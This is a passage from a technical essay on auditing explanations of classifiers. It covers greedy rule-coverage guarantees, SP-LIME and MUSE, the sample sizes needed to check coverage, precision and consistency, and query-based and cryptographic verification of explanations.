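f(S ∪ {r}) − f(S) ≥ f(T ∪ {r}) − f(T), whenever T contains all of S and r is not in T.

Coverage is submodular because any decision that a rule newly covers when added to a set of rules would also be newly covered if the rule were added to a subset of that set. Coverage is also monotone, meaning that adding a rule never lowers it. These two properties limit how far greedy selection can fall short of the best possible coverage.

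Let OPT be the number of decisions that the best k rules explain, and let Gᵢ be the number that the first i rules picked by the greedy algorithm explain.

1. The best k rules explain at least OPT − Gᵢ decisions that greedy has not reached yet.
2. At least one of these k rules must explain (OPT − Gᵢ)/k or more of them, or the k rules could not reach that total.
3. Greedy takes the rule with the largest gain, so its next pick adds at least (OPT − Gᵢ)/k. The gap to OPT therefore shrinks to at most (1 − 1/k) times its previous size.
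4. The gap starts at OPT, so after k picks it is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ · OPT, which is always less than OPT/e, where e ≈ 2.718.

Greedy therefore explains at least 1 − (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of what the best set explains. That is 75% for two picks, 67% for five and 65% for ten, and it never falls below 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. In the example, this guarantees at least 9 of the 12 decisions, and greedy explains 10. If C explained only decisions 1–3 and 7–9, all three rules would tie at six. Greedy could then pick C first, and either of the other rules would add only three more, for a total of 9.

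The same argument works for any monotone, submodular measure that starts at zero, so the guarantee also holds when some decisions count for more than others. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than this 1 − 1/e share in every case unless P = NP, which would mean that all those other hard problems also have efficient solutions. *Streaming Weak Submodularity* (Elenberg, Dimakis and colleagues, 2017) cites his result together with earlier work from 1978, and notes that better ratios are possible when the data have additional structure.

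An auditor can often get a much better guarantee than 63% for a particular case. The best k rules can explain at most the number of decisions the chosen rules already explain, plus the k largest remaining gains. In the example, greedy has explained 10 decisions and the only remaining gain is 2, so no pair of rules can explain more than 12. Suppose ten greedy picks explain 800 decisions and the ten largest remaining gains add up to 30. The best set of ten then explains at most 830, so the greedy set is within 4% of it. Computing this bound takes a single pass over the candidate rules, so a provider has little excuse for omitting it.

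The guarantee doesn't carry over to choosing features within a single rule, where a feature's gain can grow as others are added. In the SHAP calculation, for example, fixing Ana's low income gained 1/8 by itself but 1/4 after her high debt. Elenberg and colleagues handle such cases with "weak submodularity", which they measure by dividing the sum of the features' separate gains by their joint gain. For Ana's income and debt, the separate gains add up to 1/4 and the joint gain is 3/8, so the ratio is 2/3. For a submodular measure, the ratio is never below 1. Their algorithm has a guarantee that weakens as the ratio falls, provided the features arrive in random order. They used it to explain an image network's decisions by choosing five of 30 regions, and it produced explanations similar in quality to LIME's about ten times faster.

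### SP-LIME covers features

Along with LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues introduced submodular pick (SP-LIME), a method for choosing which LIME explanations to show a person who has time for only B of them. It is the best-known early use of greedy selection in this field, but it maximises something other than the number of decisions explained.

It first runs LIME on every input in a dataset and arranges the results in a table W, with one row per input and one column per feature. The entry Wᵢⱼ is the size of the weight that feature j has in the explanation of input i, without its plus or minus sign. Each feature then gets an overall importance,

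Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ).

The square root dampens the effect of very common features. If all weights are 1, a word that appears in 100 explanations has an importance of 10, and a word that appears in four has an importance of 2. The value of a set V of explanations is

c(V) = the sum of Iⱼ over all features j that have a nonzero weight in at least one explanation in V.

This is a maximum coverage problem in which the items to cover are features instead of decisions, and each feature j has weight Iⱼ. It's NP-hard too, and greedy selection has the same 1 − 1/e guarantee. Since each feature counts only once, a second explanation with the same words adds nothing, however many emails the classifier decides using those words. In the paper's toy example, two of the five explanations together cover four of the five features.

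"Coverage" in SP-LIME is therefore the total importance of the features shown, and it can be complete even when the explanations account for very little. Ana's attribution, from the loan classifier, had nonzero numbers for low income, high debt and the clean payment record, which are all the features the classifier uses. If W held such attributions for all 16 combinations, Ana's explanation alone would reach the maximum of c(V), and a second one would add nothing to it. A missed payment is enough for a refusal, and this accounts for eight of the ten refusals. A reader who saw only Ana's explanation would not learn this, and the only hint would be the minus sign on her clean record.

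Like all attributions, the explanations SP-LIME selects come with no indication of which other inputs they apply to. *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju and Caruana, 2017) criticises SP-LIME for this.

### What the SP-LIME experiments found

The 2016 experiments tested whether SP-LIME helps people notice that a classifier relies on the wrong features. In the simulated version, Ribeiro and colleagues added ten meaningless features to reviews of books and DVDs. In the training and validation data, each feature appeared in 10% of the examples of one class and 20% of the other, so a classifier could use it to help predict the class. In the test data, each appeared in 10% of both classes. The researchers then trained pairs of random forests until they found a pair with validation accuracies within 0.1% of each other but test accuracies at least 5% apart.

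A simulated user looked at B explanations for each forest and distrusted any planted feature in them. The user then chose the forest with fewer predictions that depended on distrusted features. Over 800 runs, SP-LIME led to the right choice more often than any other combination of explanation and selection method in the test. SP-LIME's lead over randomly selected LIME explanations was largest when the user saw only a few explanations. The simulated user had the advantage of recognising every planted feature on sight.

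The test with people used the newsgroup posts about Christianity and atheism. One classifier was trained on the original posts and another on a version with many of the misleading words removed. The first was more accurate on held-out posts (94.0% against 88.6%) but much less accurate on 1,638 web pages about the same subjects (57.3% against 69.0%). For each combination of methods, 100 workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who knew something about religion but not about machine learning, saw six explanations of six words each and chose the classifier they thought would do better in the real world. Most chose correctly with every combination, and they did much better with submodular pick than with random selection.

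In a further test, workers improved the worse classifier by deleting words that seemed irrelevant. Ten people each saw ten explanations and marked words to delete, and the researchers retrained the classifier without those words. Five new people then worked on each of the ten retrained classifiers, and five more on each of those that resulted, which produced 250 classifiers. Each took just under 11 minutes of human time in total. With submodular pick, people removed 200 words on average, compared with 157 with random selection, and the resulting classifiers did better on the web pages.

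These results fit what SP-LIME optimises, which is showing as many important features as possible. That is a good way to find a bad feature. None of the tests measured how many decisions the selected explanations accounted for, and the classifiers were small by today's standards.

### Objectives that also penalise length, overlap and errors

A set of rules can have high coverage and still be a poor explanation if the rules are long, contradict each other or cover the wrong decisions. Lakkaraju and Caruana's method, BETA, therefore penalizes these problems in its objective as well as rewarding coverage. *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) presents MUSE, which uses the same objective, and adds experiments on more data.

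Both methods write rules on two levels. The outer condition describes a group, and the inner rules describe how the classifier decides within that group. For the refusals of the loan classifier, the result could look like this:

- If there is a missed payment: refuse.
- If there is no missed payment: refuse if income is low and debt is high.

This version needs one more condition than the two rules "missed payment" and "low income and high debt", but it has no overlap, so every refused applicant gets exactly one reason. A user can also choose the features for the outer conditions. In the paper's example, a doctor asks how a depression classifier treats patients depending on whether they smoke and exercise.

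For a set R of such rules, the methods maximise a weighted sum of five terms:

- the number of decisions in the data that at least one rule covers;
- a constant minus the number of conditions in R;
- a constant minus the number of features that appear in both outer and inner conditions;
- a constant minus the number of times two rules apply to the same input;
- a constant minus the number of times a rule claims a different decision from the classifier's.

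There are also fixed limits on the number of rules (20 in the MUSE experiments), the length of conditions (7) and the number of groups (5).

All five terms are submodular, but their sum isn't monotone, so the greedy proof fails. Suppose R already contains "missed payment" and we add "missed payment and under 25". The new rule covers no additional applicants, but it adds two conditions and overlaps with the existing rule for four applicants, so the score goes down. The first step of the proof assumes that adding the best k rules to those already chosen gives a score of at least OPT, which doesn't follow when adding a rule can lower the score.

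BETA and MUSE use local search instead. The search starts with the single best rule, then deletes rules or exchanges them for others as long as this raises the score by more than a tiny factor. It repeats this on the remaining candidates and returns the best result. According to the theorem that Lakkaraju and colleagues rely on, the score is at least 1/(c + 2 + 1/c + δ) of the maximum, where c is the number of limits and δ can be very small. With three limits, this comes to just under 19%, which they round to a fifth.

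Guaranteeing a fifth of the maximum score doesn't guarantee a fifth of the maximum coverage, because the constants that keep each term of the objective from becoming negative can be far larger than the coverage term. With 1,000 decisions and 100 candidate conditions on each level, there are 10,000 possible pairs of outer and inner conditions, and the constant for overlap is 1,000 × 10,000², or 100 billion. The coverage term can't exceed 1,000. If all terms have equal weight, an explanation with no rules therefore gets more than 99.9999% of the maximum score and satisfies the guarantee.

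The proof also has a gap. The theorem requires every limit to be a "matroid", which means, among other things, that if one permitted set has fewer rules than another, some rule from the larger set can always be added to the smaller one without breaking the limit. The limit on groups does not have this property. For example, if the limit is five groups, a set of five rules about five different groups is permitted, and so is a set of six rules about a sixth group. But adding any rule from the second set to the first brings the number of groups to six. For BETA and MUSE, the experiments are therefore better evidence than the guarantee.

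Those experiments used records of about 86,000 defendants in bail cases, 21,000 school students and 33,000 people with or without a diagnosis of depression. The main results are for a neural network with five layers. MUSE's rules covered between 95% and 98% of the cases, and only 1% to 2% fell under more than one rule. Coverage was this high largely because Lakkaraju and colleagues had tuned the weights on a validation set to keep it from falling below 95%. High coverage alone is also easy to get. The decision lists they compared with MUSE cover 100% of cases by design, because a final "otherwise" applies to everything left over.

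Agreement with the classifier is harder to achieve. On the depression data, MUSE's explanations matched about 80% of the network's decisions with an average of ten conditions per rule, while the other methods needed at least 20 to do the same. A set of rules that covers nearly everyone can therefore still disagree with the network on one decision in five.

In a user study, 33 participants each answered five questions about the network using one kind of explanation. Those using MUSE got 94.5% right and took 160 seconds per question. Those using one of two older rule-based methods got 89.2% right in 231 seconds and 83.7% right in 369 seconds, respectively. Another 11 people, who saw versions of MUSE's rules organised around the features in the question, got 98.3% right in 78 seconds. An answer counted as right if it followed from the explanation, whether or not it matched the network's decision.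 The study therefore tested how easy the rules are to read, and it had only about 11 people per method.

### A few explanations for most images, and a long tail

Recent work on vision models returns to the basic version of the problem, which values a set by the number of decisions it explains. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) studies groups of images that a model treats alike, such as all trucks it classifies as trucks or all lakes it classifies as pastures. Its abductive explanations are sets of concepts, such as "harbour", that preserve the decision when the method erases all other concepts from the model's internal representation. Its contrastive explanations are minimal sets of concepts whose erasure changes the decision.

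Since a group of images can have thousands of different explanations, the paper defines Maximum Coverage@K as the largest number of images that K explanations can account for. It approximates this number with the greedy algorithm. In each of the four groups in its main results, five or fewer explanations accounted for every image under at least one of the three ways of erasing concepts. The next-best way needed ten or fewer.

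Most of the remaining explanations apply to only a few images each, so when the paper ranks explanations by the share of images each one covers, a few high values are followed by a long, flat tail. Explanations with one or two concepts generally cover more images than those with three or more. The coverage of individual explanations drops sharply when the paper mixes images from different groups. This is a good sign, because an explanation that applied equally well to trucks and cats would be of little use for understanding either.

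The 100% coverage figure excludes every image for which even the complete list of concepts failed to preserve the model's decision, which can happen because erasing and rebuilding a representation distorts it. The percentages are shares of the remaining images, up to 700 per group. Groups of misclassified images typically had fewer than 100, and small groups are easier to cover completely.

Each image also has many explanations, which makes it easier for a small set to cover many images. For correctly recognised cars, one search method found 548 abductive explanations per image on average, and an image counts as covered if any one of them is among the chosen five. The method tests every explanation found for one image on all the others, which is a sensible way to find explanations with wide coverage. But the chosen explanation for an image may be one of hundreds that would have done equally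 well, so the small number of chosen explanations is not evidence that the model works in only five ways.

Some of the explanations with the highest coverage look absurd. For satellite images of annual crops, the top five included "fairy" and "coal", each sufficient on its own. One of the top five for ships was "boat, sausage, wreck and sea". Either the model relies on irrelevant patterns or the method mislabels the patterns the model uses. The paper raises the second possibility for one of its models, whose representations were harder to translate into concepts. An auditor would need something other than coverage to tell which is true.

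Greedy selection takes the broad explanations first, so the ones left out when it reaches K are rare by construction. These rare explanations may matter more for an audit than the broad ones, because if a classifier treats a small group of people differently, the explanation of those decisions will probably be among them.

### One fixed set of features or a new set for each case

A provider could avoid choosing among thousands of explanations by showing the same few features for every decision. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, study how much accuracy this loses. In their model, an algorithm sees all features of a case but may show only k of them to a person, who guesses the rest from general knowledge of how the features are distributed. The person's loss is the squared difference between these guesses and the true values.

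In the 1,000 loan applications from earlier, 10% of the applicants had missed a payment, 40% had a low income, and the two were unrelated. Suppose the algorithm may show only one of these features, and the reader guesses the average for the other.

- If it always shows income, the reader guesses 0.1 for "missed payment" every time. The average loss is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. This is the best fixed choice, because income varies more and would be harder to guess.
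- If it shows the missed payment whenever there is one and income otherwise, the loss is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 for the 10% with a missed payment and 0.1² = 0.01 for everybody else. The average is 0.033.

For a reader who takes the features at face value, choosing features per case is never worse than showing the same ones every time, since an algorithm that chooses per case can still make the same choice each time. When the features are independent yes/no features, the best strategy is to show whatever is most surprising about the case. A reader who knew the strategy could do better still. Seeing an applicant's income, this reader would conclude that there was no missed payment, and the average loss would fall to 0.024. But Guo and Spiess prove that finding the best strategy for such sophisticated readers is NP-hard, even if the algorithm may show only one feature. They also give examples in which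 a strategy designed for sophisticated readers badly misleads everyone else, so they recommend designing for readers who take the features at face value.

They tested this in a simulation with survey data on 1,521 homes in the Minneapolis–St. Paul area. The simulated reader saw some of a home's features, but never its market value, and tried to infer the market value and the home's other characteristics. A reader with no information has a loss of 1.

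| Features shown | Best of the fixed lists tested | Greedy choice per home |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.762 | 0.392 |
| 3 | 0.575 | 0.249 |
| 10 | 0.385 | 0.160 |
| All 43 | 0.236 | 0.236 |

One feature chosen for each home is about as useful to the reader as ten features fixed across all homes, and ten chosen for each home are more useful than all 43. Guo and Spiess explain that features with little relevance can push the reader's estimate of a home's value in the wrong direction, and that a good selection leaves them out. This works so well because the algorithm uses each home's true value to pick the features that will lead the reader to that value.

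Choosing features for each case helps the reader because Guo and Spiess assume that the algorithm's designer and the reader want the same thing. A provider under audit may want something different from the auditor, and could pick the facts that lead to a convenient answer. A fixed list stops the provider from choosing features case by case and lets the auditor compare all decisions on the same features. The study also measures how well a reader can reconstruct a case, not how many of a classifier's decisions the features explain, so its figures don't show which approach gives an auditor better coverage. If the provider does choose features for each case, the auditor again has to select from a large collection of different explanations.

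### Close to the best available set

The greedy guarantee is relative to the best set that the same candidates allow. If the best five rules on the list explain 10% of the refusals, greedy selection meets its guarantee by explaining 6.7%. Coverage can be this low in practice. For the neural network that predicted re-arrests, the average anchor applied to 1.1% of cases, so ten average anchors would cover at most 11%, even with no overlap. A provider can therefore truthfully report that its selection is "provably near-optimal" when the set leaves nine in ten decisions unexplained.

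The candidates also determine whether the chosen rules reflect how the classifier decides. The rule "under 25" counts as explaining five of the loan classifier's ten refusals, while "low income and high debt" explains only four. If these are the only candidates and only one can be chosen, greedy selection takes the age rule, even though the classifier doesn't use age. A rule with no conditions, "refuse everybody", explains all ten refusals, so no other rule can score higher. Both choices maximize f(S) because it counts the decisions a rule gets right without penalizing those it gets wrong.

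Removing imprecise rules before the selection starts solves this problem. If the auditor admits only rules without exceptions, "under 25" and "refuse everybody" drop out, and greedy selection takes "missed payment" and then "low income and high debt". The auditor has to check the precision of each candidate separately, on enough decisions to keep sampling error small. The selection algorithm does not check the list of which rule explains which decision, so if that list is wrong, the selected explanations can be wrong even though their coverage is nearly optimal according to the list.

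## How much data an auditor needs to check explanations

Coverage and precision describe all of a classifier's decisions, but an auditor usually sees only a sample. The required sample size depends on which of the two the auditor wants to check.

### Coverage

Coverage is the easy one. The auditor fixes the set of rules, draws n fresh decisions at random and calculates the share ĉ to which at least one rule applies. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent observations, limits how far ĉ is likely to be from the true coverage c:

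Pr[ |ĉ − c| ≥ Δ ] ≤ 2 · exp(−2nΔ²)

The right-hand side equals 0.05 when Δ = √(ln 40 / (2n)), which is 0.043 for n = 1,000. An estimate from 1,000 decisions is therefore within 4.3 percentage points of the true coverage with 95% confidence. Getting within one point takes about 18,400 decisions. These sample sizes don't depend on how many features the classifier has, how many rules are in the set or how many customers the bank has.

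The decisions must be fresh because greedy selection picks rules partly because they happen to match many decisions in the sample used to choose them. Suppose 1,000 candidate rules each cover 10% of all decisions, independently of one another. In a sample of 100 decisions, the rule with the most matches will typically match about 20. A provider that picks this rule and measures its coverage on the same sample will report about 20%, twice the true figure. On another 100 decisions, the rule would match about ten.

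Hoeffding's inequality can allow for this if the auditor makes it hold for every set of rules the provider could have chosen. For sets of ten rules from 1,000 candidates, this increases the margin at 1,000 decisions from 4.3 to 17 percentage points, so collecting new decisions is usually better. The new decisions have to come from the population that the provider's claim is about, and the auditor should draw them, since a provider could pick decisions that its rules cover.

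### Precision

Only the cases that match a rule count towards its precision. In 1,000 decisions, a rule that covers 0.1% of cases is expected to apply once and has a 37% chance of not applying at all. To estimate its precision to within 4.3 percentage points, an auditor needs 1,000 matching cases, which takes about a million decisions.

The claim that a rule has no exceptions takes less data to check, because a single exception refutes it. If 59 matching cases contain no exception, the auditor can be 95% confident that the rule's precision is above 95%. Finding 59 matching cases takes about 59,000 decisions for the rule that covers 0.1% of cases. It would take about 5,400 for an anchor with 1.1% coverage, the average for the neural network that predicted re-arrests.

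The auditor can also pool the rules. If together they cover half of all decisions, a sample of 1,000 decisions contains about 500 covered ones, enough to estimate the rules' overall precision to within about six points. But pooling can hide a bad rule. If one rule accounts for one in 200 covered decisions and is always wrong, the overall precision can still be 99.5%.

### Cases that receive the same explanation

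Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, propose a pooled test that also works when explanations aren't rules. It asks whether cases with the same explanation get the same decision. They define two measures:

- Consistency: pick a case at random, then pick another from those that received the same explanation. Consistency is the probability that both got the same decision.
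- Sufficiency: pick the other case from all those to which the explanation applies, even if they received a different one. For rules, this is the average precision.

Suppose Ana's explanation is "low income and high debt" and Ben's is "missed payment". Ben doesn't count towards the consistency of Ana's explanation, but he counts towards its sufficiency because he also has a low income and high debt.

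To estimate consistency from n cases, let Nᵢ be the number of cases with the same explanation as case i, including i itself, and let Mᵢ be the number of those that also got the same decision. The estimate is

(1/n) · Σᵢ (Mᵢ − 1)/(Nᵢ − 1),

where a case with a unique explanation contributes zero. For sufficiency, Nᵢ counts the cases to which the explanation of case i applies. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that the mean squared error is at most

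4/n + ( Σ p(π) · exp(−(n − 1) · q(π)) )².

Here p(π) is the share of cases that receive the explanation π, and q(π) is the share that an auditor can use to check it. The two are equal when the auditor is checking consistency.

The second term comes from explanations that the auditor cannot compare with any others in the sample. With 1,000 cases and 100 equally common explanations, this term is negligible and the typical error is at most 0.063. With 1,000 cases and 10,000 equally common explanations, about 90% of the cases have an explanation that no other case in the sample shares, so a perfectly consistent provider would score only about 0.1. The sample therefore has to grow roughly in proportion to the number of different explanations.

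Dasgupta and colleagues saw this in an experiment with decision trees that predict incomes. A decision tree asks a series of questions about an input, and each series ends in a "leaf" with a decision. Each explanation was the series of questions the tree asked about that input, so the true scores were 1. A very small number of samples was enough for an accurate estimate with a tree of 64 leaves, but with a tree of 2,048 leaves, the estimate took 4,300 samples to reach even 0.9.

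A low score can mean that the explanations are bad or that the sample is too small. In a test on movie reviews, one explanation method highlighted every word. Its true consistency and sufficiency were both 1, but it scored 0 on each because no two reviews were the same. A method that always highlighted the first word scored 0.37 for consistency and 0.48 for sufficiency. An auditor should therefore also check the share of unique explanations, which was 100% for the first method and 39% for the second.

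A better estimator cannot solve this problem completely. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that when every explanation is unique, two explanation methods can give identical explanations in every finite sample even if one scores perfectly and the other scores 0.5.

The provider's settings also affect how easy the audit is. For one man in the income data, a precision threshold of 0.5 produced an anchor that applied to 7,438 records, 2,364 of which received it as their explanation. A threshold of 0.95 produced an anchor that applied to 1,690 records, only 53 of which received it. The estimated precision rose only from 0.95 to 0.98. A provider can make its rules look slightly better while leaving the auditor much less data to check them.

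Attributions are even harder to check, because their numbers almost never repeat exactly. In theory, SHAP is perfectly consistent because its numbers add up to the classifier's output minus a constant, so two cases with the same numbers must have the same output. But on six datasets, the estimated consistency of unrounded SHAP values was between 0 and 0.03. Rounding them to one decimal place raised it to 0.95 on the income data and 0.93 on the bank marketing data, though it stayed at 0 on the chess data. Rounding makes the test possible, but the auditor is then testing rounded explanations instead of the ones customers received.

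### Explanations that hold in a region

*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) treats an explanation as a region around the input together with a simple local classifier that is supposed to imitate the real classifier there. It doesn't require explanations to repeat. For a rule, the region is the set of inputs that satisfy its conditions, and the local classifier always gives the claimed decision. For LIME, the local classifier is the weighted sum, and the region is a neighbourhood of the input that LIME doesn't state explicitly.

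Four quantities describe such explanations:

- The local loss is the share of the data in the region on which the local classifier disagrees with the real one. For a rule, it is 1 minus the precision.
- The local mass is the share of all data that falls in the region. For a rule, it is the coverage.
- The explainability loss is the share of cases whose explanation has a local loss of at least γ, a threshold that the auditor chooses.
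- The locality, λ, is the smallest local mass of any explanation.

In the loan classifier, "missed payment" and "low income and high debt" explain the refusals. "No missed payment and low debt" and "no missed payment and higher income" explain the approvals. "Missed payment" matches 8 of the 16 combinations and the other rules match 4 each, so the locality is 1/4. None of the rules has exceptions, so the explainability loss is zero for any γ.

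Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg count the explanations whose local loss is above a threshold γ, because an average would not distinguish a few terrible explanations from many mediocre ones. Their auditor receives n random cases with decisions and explanations and cannot ask for anything else. The auditor's estimate of the explainability loss may be off by up to ε₂, and a tolerance ε₁ allows explanations whose local loss is close to γ to count either way.

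### How the sample grows as regions shrink

The obvious way to audit such explanations is to divide the records into two groups. For each explanation in the first group, the auditor finds the records from the second group that fall in its region and calculates how often the local classifier is wrong about them. If there are too few such records, the auditor skips the explanation. The result is the share of the remaining explanations whose error exceeds γ. Every region contains at least a share λ of the data, so getting k records into a region takes about k/λ records. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, it is enough to have

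1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

records. The first term is for checking enough explanations, and the second is for checking each of them accurately enough.

Their main theorem is a lower bound, which shows that no auditor can do much better in general. Let ε be the larger of the two tolerances, and let c₀ and c₁ be fixed constants. For any auditor, there are a classifier and a set of rules with locality λ such that the auditor gets the answer wrong at least a third of the time with

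c₀ / (ε · λ^(1 − c₁ε))

records or fewer. For small tolerances, this grows almost in proportion to 1/λ. The theorem assumes that both tolerances are below 1/48, that λ is smaller than ε₂² and that the data are not concentrated on single points.

The proof describes two situations that look the same to the auditor but should lead to different audit results. In a simplified version, the data fall into a million equally likely boxes, and the provider explains every decision with "everyone in this box is refused". In the first situation, the classifier approves 10% of the people in every box. In the second, it approves nobody in half of the boxes and 20% in the other half. If γ is 15%, all explanations are acceptable in the first situation and half are unacceptable in the second. But an auditor who has at most one record from each box sees about 10% approvals in both.

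Two records from the same box would help the auditor tell the situations apart, because both are approvals 1% of the time in the first situation and 2% in the second. There is an even chance of at least one such pair after only about 1,200 records. The proof therefore uses a longer list of approval rates for each situation, chosen so that pairs, triples and larger groups also look the same in both. The auditor then learns nothing about which situation is real until some box contains on the order of 1/ε records, which is unlikely until the total is close to 1/λ.

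The two bounds depend on λ in nearly the same way, but they are far apart in size. For a γ of 0.1, tolerances of 1% and a locality of one in a million, the constants in the proofs give a lower bound of about 13,000 records, below which no auditor can be reliable in every case. The upper bound, at which success is guaranteed with 95% confidence, is about 180 trillion. The theorems therefore show what increases the amount of data an auditor needs, but not how many records to collect.

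### Why the regions can be tiny

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example in which λ has to be extremely small. The data lie on three spheres with the same centre in d dimensions, where d is the number of features. The middle sphere has radius 1, and the other two are slightly smaller and slightly larger. The classifier assigns points on the middle sphere to one class and points on the other two spheres to a second class. An explanation consists of a ball around the input and a linear classifier, which divides the ball with a flat boundary.

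For any point on the outer sphere, the explanation then has a local loss of at least 1/6 or a local mass of at most 3^(1−d). The proof, which assumes at least five dimensions, goes roughly like this:

1. If the ball contains more than 3^(1−d) of the data, it must cut a wide cap out of at least one sphere, because narrow caps contain too little data in high dimensions.
2. At least half of the data in the ball then lie on two wide caps that face each other on neighbouring spheres and belong to different classes.
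3. Each point on one cap has a close counterpart on the other. A flat boundary can pass between the two points for at most a third of these pairs, because the caps curve. It gets at least one point wrong in each of the other pairs, so its error on the two caps is at least 1/3.
4. Half of the data times an error of 1/3 gives a loss of at least 1/6.

With d = 20 features, the maximum local mass is 3^(−19), or about one in 1.2 billion. An auditor would need over a billion records to expect one other case in the region. The maximum is one in 19,683 with ten features and one in 81 with five.

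This example is rather artificial, since with 20 features the gaps between the spheres are less than a millionth of the radius, and real data are unlikely to look like that. The difficulty also comes from the form of the explanation. "Refused because the distance from the centre is 1" would describe the classifier perfectly on a third of the data, but this condition is neither a ball nor a linear classifier.

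Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg believe that explanations of image classifiers have the same problem in practice. They argue that a map of the important pixels in one photo would hardly work for any other natural photo, and that the composite pictures that satisfy an image anchor are completely unrealistic. This is plausible, but they did not measure the locality of any method on real images. They accept that anchors can be auditable on tabular data with few features. *Learning Conditional Averages* (2026), which studies a more general learning problem, adds theoretical support for the claim that anchors with tiny regions take a lot of data to audit.

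### What the lower bound leaves open

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users without access to the model can never guarantee that it is trustworthy. Their argument is strong for high-dimensional data, but the problem is much more manageable for a credit model with twenty features and rules that each cover at least 1% of applicants. In that case, 100,000 records would contain about 1,000 matching cases even for the narrowest rule.

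The lower bound is also a worst-case result. For every auditor, there is some classifier and some set of explanations on which the auditor fails, but other sets may be easier to audit. In the proof, all the regions are tiny. If only a few are tiny, the auditor can still check the others, even though the locality is just as small because it is a minimum over the regions. Estimating the explainability loss is also harder than catching a provider in a false claim, since one exception can be enough to show that a claim is false.

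SHAP falls outside the framework because its explanations come with neither a region nor a local classifier. These bounds therefore don't apply to them, but that doesn't make them easier to audit. A low explainability loss isn't enough to trust a provider, because an explanation can match the classifier everywhere in its region and still mislead. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg consider a successful audit of this kind necessary but not sufficient.

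The most important restriction is that the auditor cannot choose the queries. An auditor who could choose them wouldn't have to wait for cases that match a rare rule. They could fix the rule's conditions, vary the other features and submit as many matching applications as they like. They would still need to know how the other features are distributed among real applicants who match the rule, or they would measure the rule's precision on the wrong population.

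### Auditors who choose their queries

*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) studies an auditor who can choose queries and assumes the explanations are true rather than checking them. The auditor uses them to learn whether the classifier is sensitive to a particular feature, meaning that changing this feature alone can change a decision. For example, an auditor might test home postcodes if they suspect that postcodes stand in for race.

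Without explanations, the auditor can submit random pairs of applications that differ only in the postcode. If 1% of such pairs get different decisions, about 300 pairs give a 95% chance of finding one. The form of the explanations determines how much they reduce this number.

Counterfactuals help the most. Suppose the auditor knows that the classifier computes a weighted sum, and the provider returns the closest input that gets the opposite decision. The shortest path across a flat boundary is perpendicular to it, so the change in each feature is proportional to its weight. If debt has a weight of 3, income has a weight of −2 and postcode has a weight of 0, the counterfactual changes debt and income in a ratio of 3 to −2 and doesn't change the postcode. A single query therefore gives the auditor the relative weights of all the features, however many there are.

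In the worst case, anchors may not help at all. If a classifier uses a weighted sum with no constant term, multiplying all features by the same positive number never changes the decision. An anchor that contains only such multiples of the input is true but gives the auditor no new information. The auditor then needs about as many queries as it would take to learn the classifier from its decisions alone, a number that grows in proportion to the number of features.

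Typical anchors do better. In the experiments, each anchor was a box of fixed size around a query. The auditor took up to 30 additional points from each box and knew their decisions without further queries. On the income data, this produced a more accurate estimate of the weights with less than half as many queries.

For decision trees, the explanation is the series of questions that led to the decision. The auditor changes an answer along this path to get to another branch and continues until the feature appears. In the worst case, the number of queries grows with the number of nodes in the tree, which are its questions and leaves. Yadav and colleagues ran this method 1,000 times on each of several trees. The number of queries is an average:

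| Data and feature | Tree depth | Nodes | Queries with paths | Queries with random testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, gender | 9 | 188 | 11 | 248 |
| Income, gender | 15 | 1,158 | 10 | 160 |
| Forest cover, wilderness area | 9 | 383 | 2 | 13 |
| Forest cover, wilderness area | 15 | 4,196 | 2 | 9 |
| Credit default, sex | 9 | 234 | 17 | 176 |
| Credit default, sex | 15 | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |

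The explanations reduce the number of queries by a factor of 4 to 23. But all these trees used the feature in question, so the figures measure how quickly an auditor finds a feature, not how quickly it can rule one out. To rule out a feature, the auditor has to be sure that no unexplored branch uses it, so the worst case is the relevant one.

The savings also disappear if the auditor doesn't trust the provider. Yadav and colleagues point out that if a provider answers every query with a different model from the one in use, no query can reveal the substitution. If the decisions are real but the explanations might not be, the auditor can check an anchor's stated precision by sampling points that satisfy it. Estimating the precision to within one percentage point takes about 18,400 points, by the same calculation as for coverage, while random testing needs only about 300 pairs to find a feature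 that matters in 1% of cases. Yadav and colleagues therefore recommend ignoring anchors when the provider is likely to lie.

Counterfactuals are only partly checkable. One query shows whether the altered application gets the opposite decision. To check that no closer application also gets that decision, the auditor has to search all the nearby ones, which can be computationally hard for some classifiers.

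### Proofs instead of samples

Access to the model makes much of this sampling unnecessary. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) uses formal verification to certify which features determine a network's decision. Such explanations can be too broad to be useful. In one example, the certified explanation for a handwritten digit covers a large part of the image, so the method also marks the smaller group of pixels that matter most. However, providers often refuse to share their models because they regard them as trade secrets.

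*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses two standard cryptographic tools to let a customer check a LIME explanation without seeing the model. The first is a commitment, a string the provider publishes that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. If the provider later uses different weights, they won't match the string. The second is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the customer verify that a calculation with the hidden weights was correct without learning anything else about them.

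The provider commits to its model once, before customers submit their data. For each decision, it then has to prove four things:

1. It generated the altered copies of the input correctly. The random numbers depend on one secret number from the provider and another from the customer, so the provider can't pick copies that produce a convenient explanation.
2. The committed model really gives the outputs that the explanation uses for these copies.
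3. The weight of each copy is correct. The proof looks up the exponential function in a table because the cryptographic software can't calculate it directly.
4. The final weighted sum is close to the best possible fit. The provider doesn't have to prove every step of finding it. It supplies a second set of numbers that puts a limit on how much better any other fit could be.

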